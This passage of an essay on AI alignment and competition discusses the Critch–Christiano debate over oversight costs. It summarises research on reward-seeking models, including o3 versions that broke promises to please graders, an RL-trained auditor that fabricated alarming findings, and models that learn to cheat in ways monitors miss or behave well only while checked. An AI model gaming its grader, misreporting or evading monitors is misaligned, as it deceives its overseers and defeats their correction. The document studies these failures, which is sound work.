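Another participant imagined two AI systems that each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If the only stable outcome of their rivalry is a ruthless fight for resources, they might make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are mostly aligned. But the participant also saw a reason to doubt this story, since systems so bad at making deals would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

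Critch's multiplication is a good comparison only if small losses build up uncorrected. Check-ins can correct them, so a lot depends on how hard check-ins are. One participant suggested that this was the real source of the disagreement. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, it makes sense to say, as Critch did, that the system starts out only slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive anyway.

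Amplified oversight would be valuable in either case. If check-ins become too hard for people, help from AI could make them possible again. If they stay easy but slow, making them cheaper won't persuade the boards to keep them, but making them faster might. The participant also asked whether people could stay safe through constant vigilance, using monitoring and better institutions to control somewhat misaligned systems. Christiano's second story, in which people keep adding safeguards until they can no longer check them, suggests this might work only for a while.

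The boards would be in the best position if oversight during training produced a system that they could safely leave alone. They would pay for most of the checking once, before the system started work, and the checking would cause no delay afterwards. This would require the system to learn to do what people want, not just what its overseers reward.

### Models that try to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, a person, another model or an automatic test grades a model's attempts at a task. The model can learn to do the task as its developers intended, or it can learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which is called reward-seeking. Reward hacking is different and means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a coding model could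 cheat on its tests but doesn't, because it expects a grader to notice.

A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

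The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

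The late version followed the grader in both cases, even though this went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. The difference between the copies is more informative than how often each one broke its promise. Both sets of documents made the early version much more honest, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests on harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The model's preferences among the other three changed much less. The method had also correctly identified whom a model was trying to please when the researchers had trained it to please a particular party.

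The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 results also come from a model without the safety training that companies normally add before release. So reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it is unclear how often this happens in the models that companies sell.

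### Why training can favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if no grader ever rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the reward, and a bar means an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its answers, and those answers get an average reward of 0.6 while the others get 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of answers in which the model thinks about its grader rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the grader rewards only correct answers, as long as the answers in which the model thinks about the grader are correct more often.

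In one of the paper's experiments, a very simple program learned to choose among a fixed set of actions. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality, and less common when it correlated negatively. If none of the available actions had the trait, training couldn't make it more common.

More varied training may also favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which traits training favours. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it was very unlikely at the start.

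Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 chances to learn habits that suit each kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 1,000 chances for each. But working out what the grader rewards may help with every task, so the model can practise that a million times in either case. A company that wants one model to do all its office work has a good reason to train it on varied tasks, but that variety could also make the model more reward-seeking.

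A more accurate grader would not necessarily solve this problem. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader rewards, and the grader rewards the right behavior, the model earns full marks and training has nothing to correct. The model can still behave badly when nobody grades its work or when it finds a mistake that the grader makes. Good oversight during training could therefore leave a board with an automated chief executive that behaves well only while someone is checking. The board would then have to keep checking and accept the delay.

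### When the cheap overseer is a proxy

A company can save money on oversight by training a small model to do it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find behaviours that the researchers had planted in them. It eventually scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

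The researchers' early attempts went wrong because the auditor's own reward was a proxy. When they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings or for catching a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two audits of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with no planted behaviour so that the auditor would learn not to raise false alarms. They knew what they had planted, but a company looking for faults in its AI adviser would not know what to look for.

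Cheap monitors can also cause trouble during training, because a model penalised for the cheating they detect may learn to cheat in ways they miss. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead let the model learn from the cheating that the monitor caught, but only by changing a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could remove even the kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. If it works on larger models, companies could rely on cheaper monitors without teaching their models to evade them.

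These results make it harder to say what cheap oversight would achieve. It would remove most of the reason to train on proxies if the overseer judged accurately, but if a model could fool the overseer, the company would be replacing one proxy with another while believing it had solved the problem.

### How much a careful owner would lose

Even very good oversight will probably add some overhead, so careful companies might still lose ground, though more slowly. Critch worried that organisations that aimed only to acquire resources would outcompete those that also cared about things like good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this would happen "very, very slowly". He wrote that if the average owner saves 99% of their income and you save only 95%, your share of the world will fall by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold.

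The loss is actually smaller if growth is proportional to saving. In that case, the careful owner's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

while the average owner's grows by 10,000. The careful owner's share of the world therefore falls by about 31%. To lose half, the owner would have to save only about 91.5%.

Christiano's conclusion still holds after the correction and is slightly stronger. The careful owner is still 6,900 times richer than before, and 5% of that income would pay for a great deal. Christiano added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

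But the conclusion depends on careful owners saving nearly as much as everyone else. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at 25%. An owner who kept saving 25% while the average was 99% would become about ten times richer but would keep only a thousandth of their original share. People who wanted to keep their influence would have to save far more than they do now, although this would be easier once they were much richer.

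The same calculation shows the effect that an oversight overhead would have over time. Suppose two companies start at the same size and reinvest everything they produce. One has a permanent overhead h, so it produces only 1/(1 + h) as much from the same resources, and its growth rate is lower by the same factor.

| Overhead | Relative size after the rival grows 100-fold | Relative size after the rival grows 10,000-fold |
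|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 91% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 20% | 46% | 22% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

The careful company remains a serious competitor for a very long time if its overhead is 1%. It would eventually be less than a quarter of its rival's size if its overhead were 20%, the reported compute overhead of OpenAI's monitoring, and applied to everything it did. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong reason to make the overhead of oversight small, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless while that overhead is still large.

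Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when ignoring human values might give a larger advantage. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares more about efficiency gradually gains influence and makes the whole culture more productive. The other culture follows to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, so they never meet to stop it.

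Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human values can also invest for the future. One possible answer, which he credited to Wei Dai, was that people with the same values cooperate more easily. They might share research freely, for example, while others bargain over it. But Christiano doubted that this applied to the Production Web, where companies compete for profit. An American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them.

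Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies with human goals could make the same deal. Critch didn't explain why companies devoted to production would cooperate better than the people who owned them, so this part of his argument seems weak. His worry about the boards is stronger because it depends only on a rival gaining by checking less.

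The calculations also assume that everyone keeps what they own. Christiano noted that countries lose far more to expropriation in war than to differences in saving. If a small lead lets one country seize another's resources, a 1% overhead might matter a great deal, except to states as far ahead of their rivals as those Shulman had in mind.

### When owners ask for the proxy

Even if an AI does exactly what its owners ask, they may have asked for a proxy. One participant in the 2021 discussion objected to Christiano's assumption that companies try to benefit their shareholders, arguing that they usually try to increase the value of their shares instead. A company might raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by trapping its customers, some of whom are shareholders, in a bad deal. It might also destroy a competitor in which the same people own shares, leaving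 them poorer overall.

Cheap oversight could solve some of these problems. Many investors rely on the share price because they have no practical way to judge everything a company does to them. If an AI adviser they could trust worked out that a company's pollution cost them more than its dividends were worth, they could tell the company to stop polluting.

Cheap oversight would not help when the owners gain at someone else's expense. Suppose a factory can earn an extra 100 a year by polluting a town of 1,000 people, and the pollution costs each resident 0.3.

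| Who owns the factory | Each owner's gain from profit | Each owner's loss from pollution | What the owners would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 residents, equally | 0.1 | 0.3 | Stop polluting |
| 100 of the residents, equally | 1 | 0.3 | Keep polluting |

In both cases, the town as a whole loses 300 and gains 100, and the factory's shares rise. If everyone owns the factory, better information is enough to stop the pollution. If only 100 people own it, an honest AI that is aligned with them and perfectly overseen can tell them exactly what they are doing to their neighbours, and they may still tell it to continue.

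The same is true of a police chief who wants lower crime figures in order to keep the job, and a better-aligned AI would follow the chief's instructions more effectively.

Critch expected companies to make AI reliable enough to protect their own competitive advantage, which might fall well short of what is needed to keep the whole economy safe for people. Christiano also doubted that the market would produce enough alignment, but for a different reason. He thought people would often be fairly happy with a misaligned system, as long as it seemed to do a good job and passed the best audits they could understand. Cheap oversight would help with Christiano's problem by exposing such systems, but it would do much less about Critch's, because the companies would already have the reliability they wanted.

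Governments use proxies too. For example, courts judge the Production Web's companies by how much they benefit consumers. Amplified oversight might help a court understand what else the companies were doing, but the court could not act on what it learned until legislators changed the law.

### What would still need an agreement

| Part of the pressure | What cheap oversight could do | What would remain |
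|---|---|---|
| Real goals cost more to judge | Remove most of it, if the overseer is accurate and hard to fool | Work that even an assisted person can't judge |
| Checking takes time | Remove most of it where AI can do the checking | Decisions that people have to approve before anyone acts |
| Owners ask for proxies | Help owners who chose the proxy only because their real goal was hard to judge | Owners who gain from the proxy at other people's expense |

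Competitors could solve the problem of the remaining delay by agreement, because all of them would be better off. American stock exchanges already have a rule of this kind, which normally stops all trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall by 7% in a day. A trader who stopped alone might miss a chance to sell, but nobody gains an advantage when everyone stops. A similar rule could require every company to wait a day before its AI made certain irreversible decisions, such as buying up a region's farmland. Competition law might prevent companies from agreeing on this among themselves, so a government would probably have to approve or impose the rule.

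Some participants in the 2021 discussion thought aligned AI could arrange such deals. One asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't warn its board about where the competition was leading, propose a way for all the companies to slow down, and start negotiating with the others. That seems plausible if each system is well aligned and can check that the others are keeping their promises. This approach would be less useful to boards that had already told their systems to stop consulting them. The companies would also have to reach a deal before the least careful among them were strong enough to ignore it.

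Christiano thought researchers could make progress most easily by aligning each system with its own user, because most of the overhead came from poor alignment. Critch expected companies to pay for much of the alignment work themselves, and wanted new researchers to work on agreements instead. In the boards' dilemma, the two kinds of work support each other, because quick and reliable checks make an agreement easier to accept, and an agreement removes the temptation to skip any checks that are still slow.

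But an agreement among competitors would not help the factory's neighbours. Rival factories could all agree to keep polluting, since each profits from it and none bears most of the harm. To change what the owners want their AI to do, courts or governments would have to make them pay for the damage or forbid the pollution.
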